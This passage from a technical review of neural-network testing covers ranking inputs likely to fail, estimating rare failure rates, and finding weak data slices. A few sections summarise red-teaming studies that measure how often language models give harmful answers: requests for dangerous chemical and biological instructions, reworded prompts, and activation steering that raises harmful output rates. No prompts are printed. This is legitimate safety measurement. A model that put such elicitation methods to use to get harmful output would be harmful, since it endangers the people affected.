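| Ordinary | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The isolated input scores well below the one near the boundary on ambiguity alone. Adding atypicality makes their scores almost equal, and the ordinary input still scores lowest.

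Li's team compared DuFP with 22 other rankings on four image collections and two text collections. Each collection had three versions: ordinary inputs, inputs with corruptions such as noise, blur or typing errors, and an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs. DuFP had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 settings and the second highest in the other four.

The older output measures also did well, with average ranks between 5.8 and 6.7 among all the methods. Recent methods designed for test prioritisation had average ranks between 5.8 and 10.7, although they generally used more information and computing time.

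### A comparison that undersells surprise

In the DuFP study, Li's team ranked inputs by surprise coverage rather than by surprise itself. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. Its various forms scored between 49 and 61, hardly better than a random order, but this result may not apply to surprise itself.

This conversion discards most of the information. Ranking inputs by the coverage they add selects one from each section, whether the section is surprising or not. After that, no input can add coverage, so the rest of the order is arbitrary. In Feng's experiment on digits, 531 of the 10,000 images were enough to bring the distance form to its maximum coverage. Li's team cite Weiss and Tonella as the precedent for the conversion, but Weiss and Tonella tested both versions and found that raw surprise often did better.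 On digits, the distance form scored 92 when they used it directly and about 65 when they converted it to coverage.

The DuFP results are therefore weak evidence against surprise, and they partly support it, because DuFP's ambiguity score divides the distance to the predicted class by the distance to another class, much as the distance form of surprise does. Part of DuFP's advantage may come from this idea, which was already in the 2018 paper. Comparing DuFP directly with raw surprise would show how much the rest of the method adds.

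### When half the inputs are adversarial

Output measures and DuFP differed most on the mixed sets. The table compares DeepGini and DuFP with a ranking by neuron coverage, which starts with the inputs that activate the most neurons.

| Collection | DeepGini, ordinary | DuFP, ordinary | DeepGini, mixed | DuFP, mixed | Neuron coverage, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 84 | 87 | 52 | 67 | 63 |
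| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77 | 79 | 50 | 56 | 55 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 89 | 91 | 50 | 66 | 69 |
| Photographs (ImageNet-100) | 87 | 87 | 84 | 85 | 67 |
| News articles (AG News) | 85 | 86 | 76 | 76 | 43 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) | 91 | 96 | 83 | 85 | 25 |

On the first three collections, DeepGini dropped to about 50, so its order was no better than random. DuFP scored 67 and 66 on clothing and house numbers. If every attack succeeded, slightly more than half the inputs were failures and the highest possible APFD was about 73 or 74, so DuFP's scores were fairly close to the maximum.

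Weiss and Tonella had expected output measures to have an advantage on adversarial inputs. They argued that most attacks make the smallest change that flips the answer, so the original class keeps a high score and the input looks uncertain. Feng's results fit this argument, with a rescaled APFD of 0.99 for DeepGini on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial digits. The opposite result is probably due to attacks that go further. An attack that stops as soon as the answer flips leaves the input just past the boundary, but one that continues for a fixed number of steps can make the network as confident in the wrong answer as it would be in a right one.

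DeepGini did much better on ImageNet-100 and DBPedia, but many of the attacks there must have failed. An APFD of 85 is possible only if at most about 30% of the inputs are failures. Half the inputs in each set were adversarial, so at least about 40% of those can't have fooled the model. These two results are therefore weak evidence of how well DeepGini works against strong attacks.

Neuron coverage beat every other method on the mixed house numbers. It also scored 67 on the ordinary house numbers, so the main reason on this collection can't be that the attacks activated unusual internal states, as Li's team suggest they may have. For some reason, images that activate more of this network's neurons are harder for it. On DBPedia the relationship was the opposite, and a tester would have done much better by reversing the coverage ranking. A tester without labels can't know which direction is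 right for a new network, so the win on house numbers is a weak reason to use coverage.

### Asking earlier versions of the network

A network's training history can also reveal errors that its final outputs hide. Developers often save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, rank inputs by how much the softmax scores differ between these checkpoints and the final network. With K checkpoints, the variability of an input is

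V(x) = (1/2K) · Σₘ Σ꜀ |p꜀⁽ᵐ⁾(x) − p꜀(x)|,

where p꜀⁽ᵐ⁾(x) is checkpoint m's score for class c and p꜀(x) is the final network's score.

Suppose the final network gives two inputs the same scores, (0.9, 0.1), but an earlier checkpoint gave the first input (0.88, 0.12) and the second (0.3, 0.7). With this one checkpoint, V is 0.02 for the first input and 0.6 for the second. Any measure that uses only the final outputs rates the two inputs as equally safe, even though the network's predicted class for the second input changed after the checkpoint.

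The method, NCIP, is named after neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers, in which the activations for each class bunch together and the classes' weight vectors spread out until the angles between them are nearly equal. NCIP measures how equal the angles are at each checkpoint, then picks 30 checkpoints that cover a wide range of values. It puts V and the margin measure on the same scale and adds them.

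Liu's team tested 14 combinations of dataset and network, using a version of APFD in which a perfect order always scores 1. NCIP scored best on ordinary inputs in 13 of them. Its lead over DeepGini was usually 0.02 or less, but on film reviews with a transformer network it scored 0.84 and DeepGini 0.73. Which checkpoints are used seems to matter more than using checkpoints at all. Variability alone, without the neural-collapse rule, averaged 0.885, about the same as DeepGini's 0.883. With the rule, it averaged 0.903.

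Surprise also performed better in this study than in the DuFP study. Its distance form beat DeepGini in 6 of the 14 combinations and never scored more than 0.03 below it.

On adversarial inputs, NCIP averaged 0.94, DeepGini 0.90 and a random order 0.83. The random score is high because most of these inputs were failures. TDPR, an older method that learns from the training history, did slightly better than NCIP, at 0.95. DeepGini helped somewhat here, unlike on DuFP's mixed house numbers.

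Neither paper tests DuFP against NCIP, and the papers use different networks and attacks, so the published figures can't show which method is better. DuFP needs the training data and the activations of one network, while NCIP needs saved checkpoints but no training data when it ranks the inputs. Someone testing a model bought from another company may have neither the training data nor the checkpoints.

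Liu's team also checked whether the top of the ranking contained different kinds of failure, which APFD does not measure because it treats every misclassified input as a separate fault. They counted distinct pairs of right and wrong labels, such as a dog labelled as a cat. In the top 5% of inputs from a 100-class dataset, NCIP found 374 such pairs and DeepGini found 360. Label pairs are a crude way to define kinds of failure, but by this measure the output ranking found many different ones.

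### When activations are worth the trouble

For ordinary test inputs, the outputs are usually enough. DuFP beat DeepGini on these inputs by 0.5 to 5 points. On the house numbers, its 2-point lead moved the average failure about 560 places up a list of 26,032. That could be worthwhile if a doctor has to label each input, and the extra computing time is small by comparison. DuFP took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes per collection, while the output measures took less than a tenth of a second. For a first look at a new model, though, sorting by the highest softmax score gets most of the benefit with one line of code.

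Activations clearly helped when someone had deliberately made the network confident in wrong answers. The evidence for naturally rare inputs is weaker. On corrupted images and text, DuFP's lead over DeepGini was only 0.6 to 2.4 points, no larger than on ordinary inputs. Noise, blur and typing errors are only a small part of what can go wrong. None of these experiments used inputs such as a flooded road or an animal missing from the training photographs, on which a network might be confident for the same reason as at x = 10. Activations could help more on such inputs, but nobody has shown this with the methods compared here.

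Which inputs are worth labelling also depends on what the labels are for. An unfamiliar input can be useful for retraining even when the network already answers it correctly. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between distance surprise and the output measures for choosing retraining inputs. On a mixture of ordinary and corrupted clothing images, retraining on randomly chosen inputs raised accuracy from 72.2% to 75.2%. Compared with random choice, DeepGini added 1.3 points and distance surprise added 1.4.

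Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers. A steering model has no softmax scores, so a tester can't use DeepGini on it, but the likelihood and Mahalanobis forms of surprise still work. For text generation, Liu and colleagues tried NCIP on two small, old language models and counted an output as a failure if it overlapped too little with a reference text. NCIP came first on one model and close to first on the other. This is too little evidence to judge NCIP on current models, whose answers can be wrong in ways that word overlap doesn't measure.

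A tester who doesn't know whether confident errors are a problem can check by using part of the labelling budget for inputs on which the network is confident, including some with surprising activations. If the network is wrong much more often on the surprising inputs than on the rest, the tester can use activations to find failures that the outputs don't reveal.

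## How often will a failure occur that testing has rarely or never seen?

Ranking and searching help a tester find failures quickly, but neither shows how often those failures will occur in use. DeepXplore, for example, altered images until its models disagreed, so its total of 24,470 disagreements is a poor measure of how often they disagree on ordinary images. Frequency matters when a developer decides whether to release a model. If a language model answers a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure will occur about 1,000 times a day, while a one-in-a-trillion failure will occur about once in three years. A search might find either one, and the tester could not tell from the failing input which it was.

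To estimate a failure rate, a tester needs test inputs with the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use, or a way to correct for the difference.

### What a test run without failures proves

Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random from the conditions of use, and the model passes every test. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

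(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the small network in the first section, which fails on 0.5% of inputs, it gives 3/0.005 = 600 tests, close to the exact answer of 598. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about three million tests. Running them takes three and a half days at a tenth of a second each, but the tester also needs an oracle to check three million outputs.

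The true rate may be far below 3/n, or even zero. The rule assumes the tests are independent, so a thousand altered copies of one photograph don't count as a thousand tests. If the developer changes the model after a failure, the count has to start again, preferably with new inputs.

A model that is good enough can easily miss this standard. Suppose the limit is one failure in a million and the true rate is half that. Three million tests will then produce 1.5 failures on average, and the chance of none is e^−1.5, or about 22%. The tester would reject an acceptable model nearly four times out of five. Allowing a few failures solves this but requires more tests. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report on testing systems such as driverless trains, gives a formula for the number. For small rates, and a 5% chance of each kind of wrong verdict, it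 reduces to

n ≈ 1.645² · (√p + √p₀)² / (p₀ − p)²,

where p₀ is the limit and p the true rate. In this example, n is about 32 million.

### Importance sampling

A tester can get by with far fewer runs by drawing inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then correcting for the change. This is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in use and q(x) its probability in the test. A failure on x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures, so

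estimated rate = (1/n) · Σ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where fail(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise.

The small network fails when its two inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, add up to more than 1.9. Suppose a tester draws both inputs from between 0.8 and 1. These inputs cover a square with an area of 0.04, so each failure gets a weight of 0.04. The failing triangle fills an eighth of the square, so 1,000 tests produce about 125 failures, which gives an estimate of 125 · 0.04/1,000 = 0.005, the true failure rate. The standard error is about 8% of that rate. With 1,000 inputs from the whole range, the tester would expect only five failures and a standard error of 45%.

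The correction works only if q(x) is above zero for every failing input. If the network also failed in the opposite corner, where both inputs are close to 0, the tester would never draw those inputs and would still report 0.5%, with the same small standard error. If q(x) is tiny for some failures, most runs miss them and give an estimate that is too low. An occasional run includes one with an enormous weight and gives an estimate that is far too high.

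To use the formula to get a failure rate from a search like DeepXplore's, the tester would have to calculate how likely the search was to generate each input. Most search tools don't provide this probability.

### Multilevel splitting

Another method, multilevel splitting, breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. It needs a score s(x) that rises as an input gets closer to failure and reaches 0 when the model fails. For a classifier, this could be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. The tester then works through a series of thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on, up to 0:

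P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ last threshold).

The usual version sets the thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw N inputs from the distribution of use and compute their scores.
2. Set the threshold so that a tenth of the inputs reach it, and discard the others.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N inputs again. Move each copy by many small random steps that preserve the original distribution, and reject any step that takes it below the threshold.
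4. Repeat with the new inputs until the threshold reaches 0.

*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) gives the same formula and notes that engineers also know the method as subset simulation.

If each of six stages has a probability of 0.1, the product is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 2,000 inputs per stage, this takes 12,000 runs. In the ideal case, where the inputs at every stage are independent, the estimate for each stage has a relative standard error of 6.7%, and the product of the six estimates has a relative standard error of about 16%. Random sampling would take about 37 million runs to reach the same precision.

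In practice, the inputs are not independent, because step 3 starts from copies. If the copies don't move far enough, 2,000 inputs may give little more information than the 200 survivors they came from. Moving them further takes more runs, which the figure of 12,000 does not include.

A poor score can do more damage. A score based on the small network's output, for example, would be the same for nearly every input, so the tester couldn't use it to choose which ones to keep. The language model in the first section that failed when a fraction was 2/7 poses a similar problem, since its answers for 1/7 or 3/7 may be no worse than usual. If a model has two kinds of failure and the score rises early for only one, the first stages can discard every input that would have led to the other. The estimate is then too low, and the tester can't tell that from the results.

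### The first use on neural networks

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied splitting to neural networks. Its main test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, along with 500 properties the network should satisfy. Formal methods had already shown that 172 of the properties had counterexamples and the other 328 had none. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Random sampling with 10 billion inputs missed eight of the rarest. Splitting typically took three seconds per property, and random sampling took about three minutes.

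Splitting used far more runs here than in the ideal case. At each stage, Webb's team kept 10,000 inputs and moved each one 1,000 times, which took about 10 million runs. At those settings, a failure with a probability of one in a million takes 50 to 60 million runs, and the same number of random inputs would contain 50 or 60 failures. Splitting needs fewer runs than random sampling once failures are rare enough, because each further factor of ten adds only one stage, while random sampling needs ten times as many inputs. The team could also have used far fewer moves, since 100 instead of 1,000 made little difference on this network.

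The team then tested image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, and the estimates matched those from random sampling wherever failures were common enough to check. The image classifiers needed more moves than the collision network. Keeping half the inputs at each stage instead of a tenth made the estimates less accurate for the rarer failures.

In one experiment, the team treated any probability below e^−250, or about 10^−109, as zero. Nobody can check an estimate near that limit by sampling. An estimate of zero is also weaker than a formal proof that no failures exist, because the search may have missed a region that contains some.

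The image results also depend on an artificial distribution, because Webb's team took one picture and assumed that every small change to its pixels was equally likely. The resulting probability measures robustness around that picture, not how often the classifier will fail on new photographs. The team adds that if an attacker chooses the inputs, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than the failure rate.

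### Rare outputs of language models

Splitting is harder to use on text because a tester can't change a word by a small amount. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared other methods on three small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice for the next token.

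Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, such as random English words or random pieces of Python code. They ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure the true rates. For each distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs, so random sampling would nearly always have found nothing.

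Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first uses gradients to find input tokens that raise the target's score and draws those tokens more often, treating each position separately. The second changes one token at a time and can find combinations of tokens that raise the score. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, perhaps because combinations matter more in larger models.

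The other two methods estimate the rate without finding any input that produces the target. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, records the activations just before the output layer and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, so the method may count combinations that never occur in practice.

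Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall. Quadratic logit decomposition came next, and a simple bell-curve extrapolation was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token. Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with

loss = r − ln r − 1,

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, which makes sense if missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. However, many of the estimates were exactly zero, for which the loss is infinite. To avoid this, the authors adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. A developer facing a real rare failure couldn't do that, because the true rate is what the developer wants to know.

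Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed this adjustment and used a loss that stays finite at zero. On the same models and tokens, importance sampling often gave the rarest targets a probability of zero, and quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate their probabilities. Parulekar and Liu also tried splitting on the activations, which vary continuously even though text doesn't. Splitting gave estimates that were less biased but more scattered from token to token. It did better, or about as well, when the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates equally. Quadratic logit decomposition could do better when the loss penalized underestimates much more, because its estimates tend to be too high.

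Splitting on activations may reach activations that no actual text would produce. Even the "true" rates are uncertain, because a token with a rate of one in a billion turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of about 48% of the rate.

Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue methods that don't look for failing inputs. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can feasibly recover the input, importance sampling would find no input that gives a chosen code. But a tester could easily estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random.

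Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) took this idea further in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They start from a known input distribution and calculate the approximate averages and correlations of the activations layer by layer, along with higher-order corrections, without running any inputs through the network. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as random sampling, and its advantage grew as the events got rarer. But these networks had random weights. Training gives the weights a structure that the calculation doesn't assume, so we can't yet infer much from this result about trained language models.

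### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small sample

Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so a query that has produced only safe answers may still produce a harmful one on the next try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each query in a small test would produce a given bad output, even if it hadn't done so yet. They then used the highest probabilities in that sample to predict the highest in a much larger one.

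Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums, suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k).

The team found C and k by fitting a straight line, on suitable logarithmic scales, to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ of producing a bad output, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If the pattern continues, it will shrink to 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no bad output, but the forecast is that a larger deployment will include queries that produce one fairly often.

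In the main experiments, another model wrote requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the data.

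The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, which is much larger than you would expect from these shares. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Each forecast uses only ten data points, so one unusual request can change the slope considerably.

Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

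Another forecast from the same data is the chance of at least one bad output across all queries. This can be high even if every query looks safe. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 probability of producing a bad output, the chance is about 63%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, directly estimated the rate of harmful answers instead of using a fixed sentence. They altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and used importance sampling to estimate the original model's rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model, but it requires access to the model's internals, and another language model had to judge which answers were harmful.

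The team also sampled the original models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the likeliest next token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. Rewording a request could greatly change its estimated rate of harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate rose from about one in eight million to 28%. The team could not check the lower figure with only 10,000 samples, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers quickly.

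Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But each request had 25 rewordings, which they split at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The forecasts were therefore tested mostly on new wordings of familiar requests, whose risk is easier to predict than that of new requests. Jones's team also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution. Neither study shows how accurate the forecasts are when users start asking for different things.

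### The answer depends on the assumed inputs

All of these methods require choosing an input distribution, and a different choice can change the estimate by orders of magnitude. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They used splitting to estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Because text doesn't vary continuously, they drew random numbers and used a second language model's vocabulary to convert them into prompts. The method needs only the outputs of the model under test, so they could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models, in some cases with as few as 200 runs.

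Changing the second model changed the prompts, and the estimated rates changed substantially with them. Strings of tokens chosen this way are also unlikely to resemble what people type. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using their figures to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against treating them as rates in actual use.

Wiesbrock shows how much the mix of inputs affects accuracy, even for a simple classifier. Suppose it recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. With the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have got this figure by weighting the accuracy for each animal by its real share.

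The mix matters more for rare failures, because their rates can differ between conditions by far more than 5% differs from 15%. Suppose a driving model fails once in a million ordinary scenes but once in 100 scenes with a flooded road. If one scene in 10,000 has a flooded road, the overall failure rate is about two in a million. If one in 1,000 does, the rate is about 11 in a million. A developer who knew the failure rate in each condition exactly, but mistook one of these flood frequencies for the other, would get the overall rate wrong by a factor of more than five.

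How often conditions occur together is especially hard to judge. Wiesbrock gives the example of lightning and storms. If each occurs 1% of the time, treating them as independent gives a combined frequency of one in 10,000. But if half of all storms bring lightning, the true figure is one in 200. Wiesbrock proposes listing everything the system may encounter, with the frequency of each item and how the items depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates how often each combination occurs and draws test cases at those frequencies. He suggests generating many of the tests by simulation, because labelling enough real examples would take too long.

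Ideally, the developer would keep dividing the conditions until the failure rate was the same throughout each group. Wiesbrock says this is hardly possible in practice but argues that even a rough model is better than none. A rough model is still a poor basis for claiming one failure in a million, because an error in the estimated frequency of a single condition can outweigh everything the tests have measured. Reweighting old results also doesn't help with a condition that nobody thought to list, or with one that no test included, which has no failure rate to weight.

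An accurate overall rate can also hide a dangerous difference between groups. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million on the track. Suppose it misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are the same size, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although one group faces 200 times the risk of the other. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately. By the rule of three, showing that each group meets it would take about 300 million tests per group without a failure.

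## What do a model's failures reveal about its training data, and what do they hide?

A network learns its behaviour from its training data, so the data is an obvious place to look for the cause of a failure. Developers can sometimes trace the failure to faulty training examples. Pei and colleagues demonstrated this with DeepXplore, using faults they had planted themselves.

### Finding mislabelled digits

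DeepXplore trained two copies of a digit classifier on the 60,000 MNIST training images, one with the correct labels and one with 30% of the 9s relabelled as "1". It then searched for inputs that the clean classifier labelled "9" and the polluted one labelled "1". The training images most similar in structure to those inputs were treated as mislabelled. This method found 95.6% of the mislabelled images, or about 1,700 out of 1,800.

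However, the method requires the training set, which an outside tester rarely has. The tester must also know which mistake to look for, and ten digits allow 90 combinations of a right and a wrong label. The clean twin is the hardest requirement to meet. A developer who has clean labels for the same images can find every changed label by comparing the two lists. A developer who has only the clean model could run it on all the images labelled "1" and inspect those it classifies as 9s. Clean classifiers of this kind are right about 99% of the time, so this would probably find nearly all the mislabelled images without any search for new inputs.

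The 95.6% also doesn't account for false alarms, and Pei's team don't report how many correctly labelled images they flagged. A developer could find 100% of the mislabelled images by flagging everything labelled "1", but more than three quarters of the flagged images would be genuine 1s. Similarity alone can't identify the mislabelled images either, because about 4,200 correctly labelled 9s look just like the 1,800 that were mislabelled as 1s.

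In another experiment, the team measured how different two classifiers must be before DeepXplore can find an input that they classify differently. They trained variants of a small digit classifier, each differing from the original in one respect, and counted the search steps to the first disagreement, averaging over 100 seeds. In the table, a filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image.

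| What differed | Size of the difference | Average steps to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1 | none within 1,000 |
| Training images | 100 | 616 |
| Training images | 1,000 | 504 |
| Training images | 10,000 | 257 |
| Filters per layer | 1 | 70 |
| Filters per layer | 4 | 19 |
| Rounds of training | 5 | 454 |
| Rounds of training | 40 | 210 |

Two models disagreed much sooner when they differed by one filter per layer than when their training sets differed by 10,000 images, a sixth of the collection. A disagreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that their training data differed, unless the tester knows that everything else was the same.

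For a single image, finding nothing in 1,000 search steps doesn't prove that the two classifiers are identical. An ordinary digit also has thousands of close equivalents in the collection, so leaving it out should matter very little. Leaving out the only training image of a rare condition might matter far more, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Grouping failures into slices

Most developers don't have a clean twin. They have a labelled test set on which the model made a few hundred errors, and they want to know what the errors have in common. Slice discovery tools look for slices, or groups of related inputs, that the model often gets wrong. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, present a tool of this kind for images and medical recordings. It works in three steps:

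1. Convert each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a network such as CLIP that has learned from images and their captions. Images with similar content get similar embeddings.
2. Sort the inputs into groups. Each group has its own typical embeddings, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of model predictions.
3. Average the embeddings in a group, subtract the average for the class, and pick the phrase whose embedding best matches what is left. For a group of misclassified cars at night, the subtraction removes what all cars share and should leave something close to "night".

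The second step chooses the groups that make the whole dataset most probable. For an input with embedding z, correct label y and prediction ŷ, group j contributes

P(j) · P(z | j) · [P(y | j) · P(ŷ | j)]^γ.

When γ is large, the tool mostly groups inputs by the type of error, such as false alarms, and when γ is small, mostly by how alike they look.

To measure how well this works, Eyuboglu's team built 1,235 test cases with known answers, each with a dataset, a model and at least one slice on which the model did badly. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the slice's correct name or a synonym first, out of thousands of phrases, in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model was weak on the slice. Since Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices, its failure to find any in a model is poor evidence that the model has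 none. The team warns that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

CLIP was a better guide to the tested model's weaknesses than the model's own last-layer activations. On photographs, groups based on CLIP matched the known slices better by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when the model was relying on a misleading clue. Eyuboglu and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a model that uses a clue probably has information about it in its activations. But a model that has learned nothing useful about night scenes may have no activations that separate them from day scenes.

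Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search directly for inputs that are both wrong and close together. Their method, MCSD, links each embedding to its k nearest neighbours, with qᵢⱼ = 1 if input j is among the nearest neighbours of input i and 0 otherwise. It then gives each input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ + λ · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ · wⱼ · qᵢⱼ,

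where the loss is the model's error on one input and the weights may not add up to more than a set share of the dataset. The inputs with the highest weights form the slice.

Suppose a slice holds three images and λ is 0.5. Three unrelated failures, each with a loss of 2, score 6. A second set has two failures with a loss of 2 and one image the model got right, with a loss of 0.1, and all three are nearest neighbours of one another. Their losses add up to 4.1, and their similarity adds 0.5 · 6 = 3, because the double sum counts each of the three pairs twice. The second set scores 7.1, so MCSD selects it even though the model was right about one of the images. Raising λ produces slices that are easier to describe but contain fewer errors.

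On the benchmark from the Domino paper, Yu's team measured what share of the ten most typical inputs in a discovered slice belonged to the known slice. MCSD averaged 61% for rare slices, 61% for slices with wrong labels and 47% for slices with misleading correlations, while Domino averaged 53%, 52% and 36%. MCSD also scored much higher on compactness, the density of links within a slice, but this was almost inevitable because MCSD maximises compactness. Because MCSD uses the loss, it also works for tasks such as object detection, where a model's output is more than a single label.

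### Can people tell what a slice has in common?

A developer can't do much with a group of photographs until somebody describes what they have in common. If the model misses stop signs in snow, for example, the company can collect more photographs of snow or delay the launch in cold regions. If the description is wrong, the company wastes the effort.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people get these descriptions right. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and made 60 groups of up to 20 photographs. A third of the groups came from Domino, a third came from another tool called PlaneSpot, and a third were random collections of errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups and described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers collected new photographs that matched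 each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on the object in general.

Students were right 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The check may also have favored Domino, because the researchers used CLIP to find the matching photographs and Domino uses CLIP to form its groups.

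The students also often disagreed with each other. Three students saw each group. For the groups from the two tools, all three gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time, and they gave three different descriptions 30% of the time.

A description was no more likely to be correct when it fitted most of the photographs in a group. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the tools' groups. For example, suppose a model misses 30% of all trains and also 30% of trains in snow. If the test set has 100 photographs of trains in snow, 30 of them are failures, which is enough for a tool that looks for similar failures to fill a group of 20. Every photograph in that group shows snow, even though snow doesn't affect how often the model misses trains.

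The study is least informative about rare conditions. Johnson's team left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they couldn't find 15 photographs to check each one against, and some of those may have described the corner cases a tester is looking for.

For text, a language model can reduce the work of checking. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, consider a classifier that seems to mistake harmless comments about Muslims for abuse. A developer who searches for the words "Muslim" and "Islam" will miss comments that refer to the group in other ways. Their tool, SemSlicer, asks a language model whether each comment is about Muslims and returns the ones that are. It isn't always obvious which comments belong, however. One match is about political regression in Turkey, which a developer could reasonably consider a different subject.

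### Why a weak slice may not be a scarce one

Suppose a developer has properly checked that a classifier gets 30% of night photographs wrong and 5% of the rest. Any of the situations in this invented example could produce that 30%, so the developer can't conclude from it alone that the training data had too few night photographs.

| Cause of the errors | Night photographs in the training data | What would help |
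|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | 0.1% | More night photographs |
| Wrong labels | 20% | Correcting the labels |
| Misleading correlation | 20% | Night photographs that break the correlation |
| Inherent difficulty | 20% | A better camera |
| Limited capacity | 20% | A larger network |

The first three causes are common enough that Eyuboglu and colleagues built their benchmark around them. They made some slices weak by reducing a subclass to 1–10% of its class, others by giving 1–30% of a subclass the wrong label, and others by making the correct answer coincide with another feature of the image.

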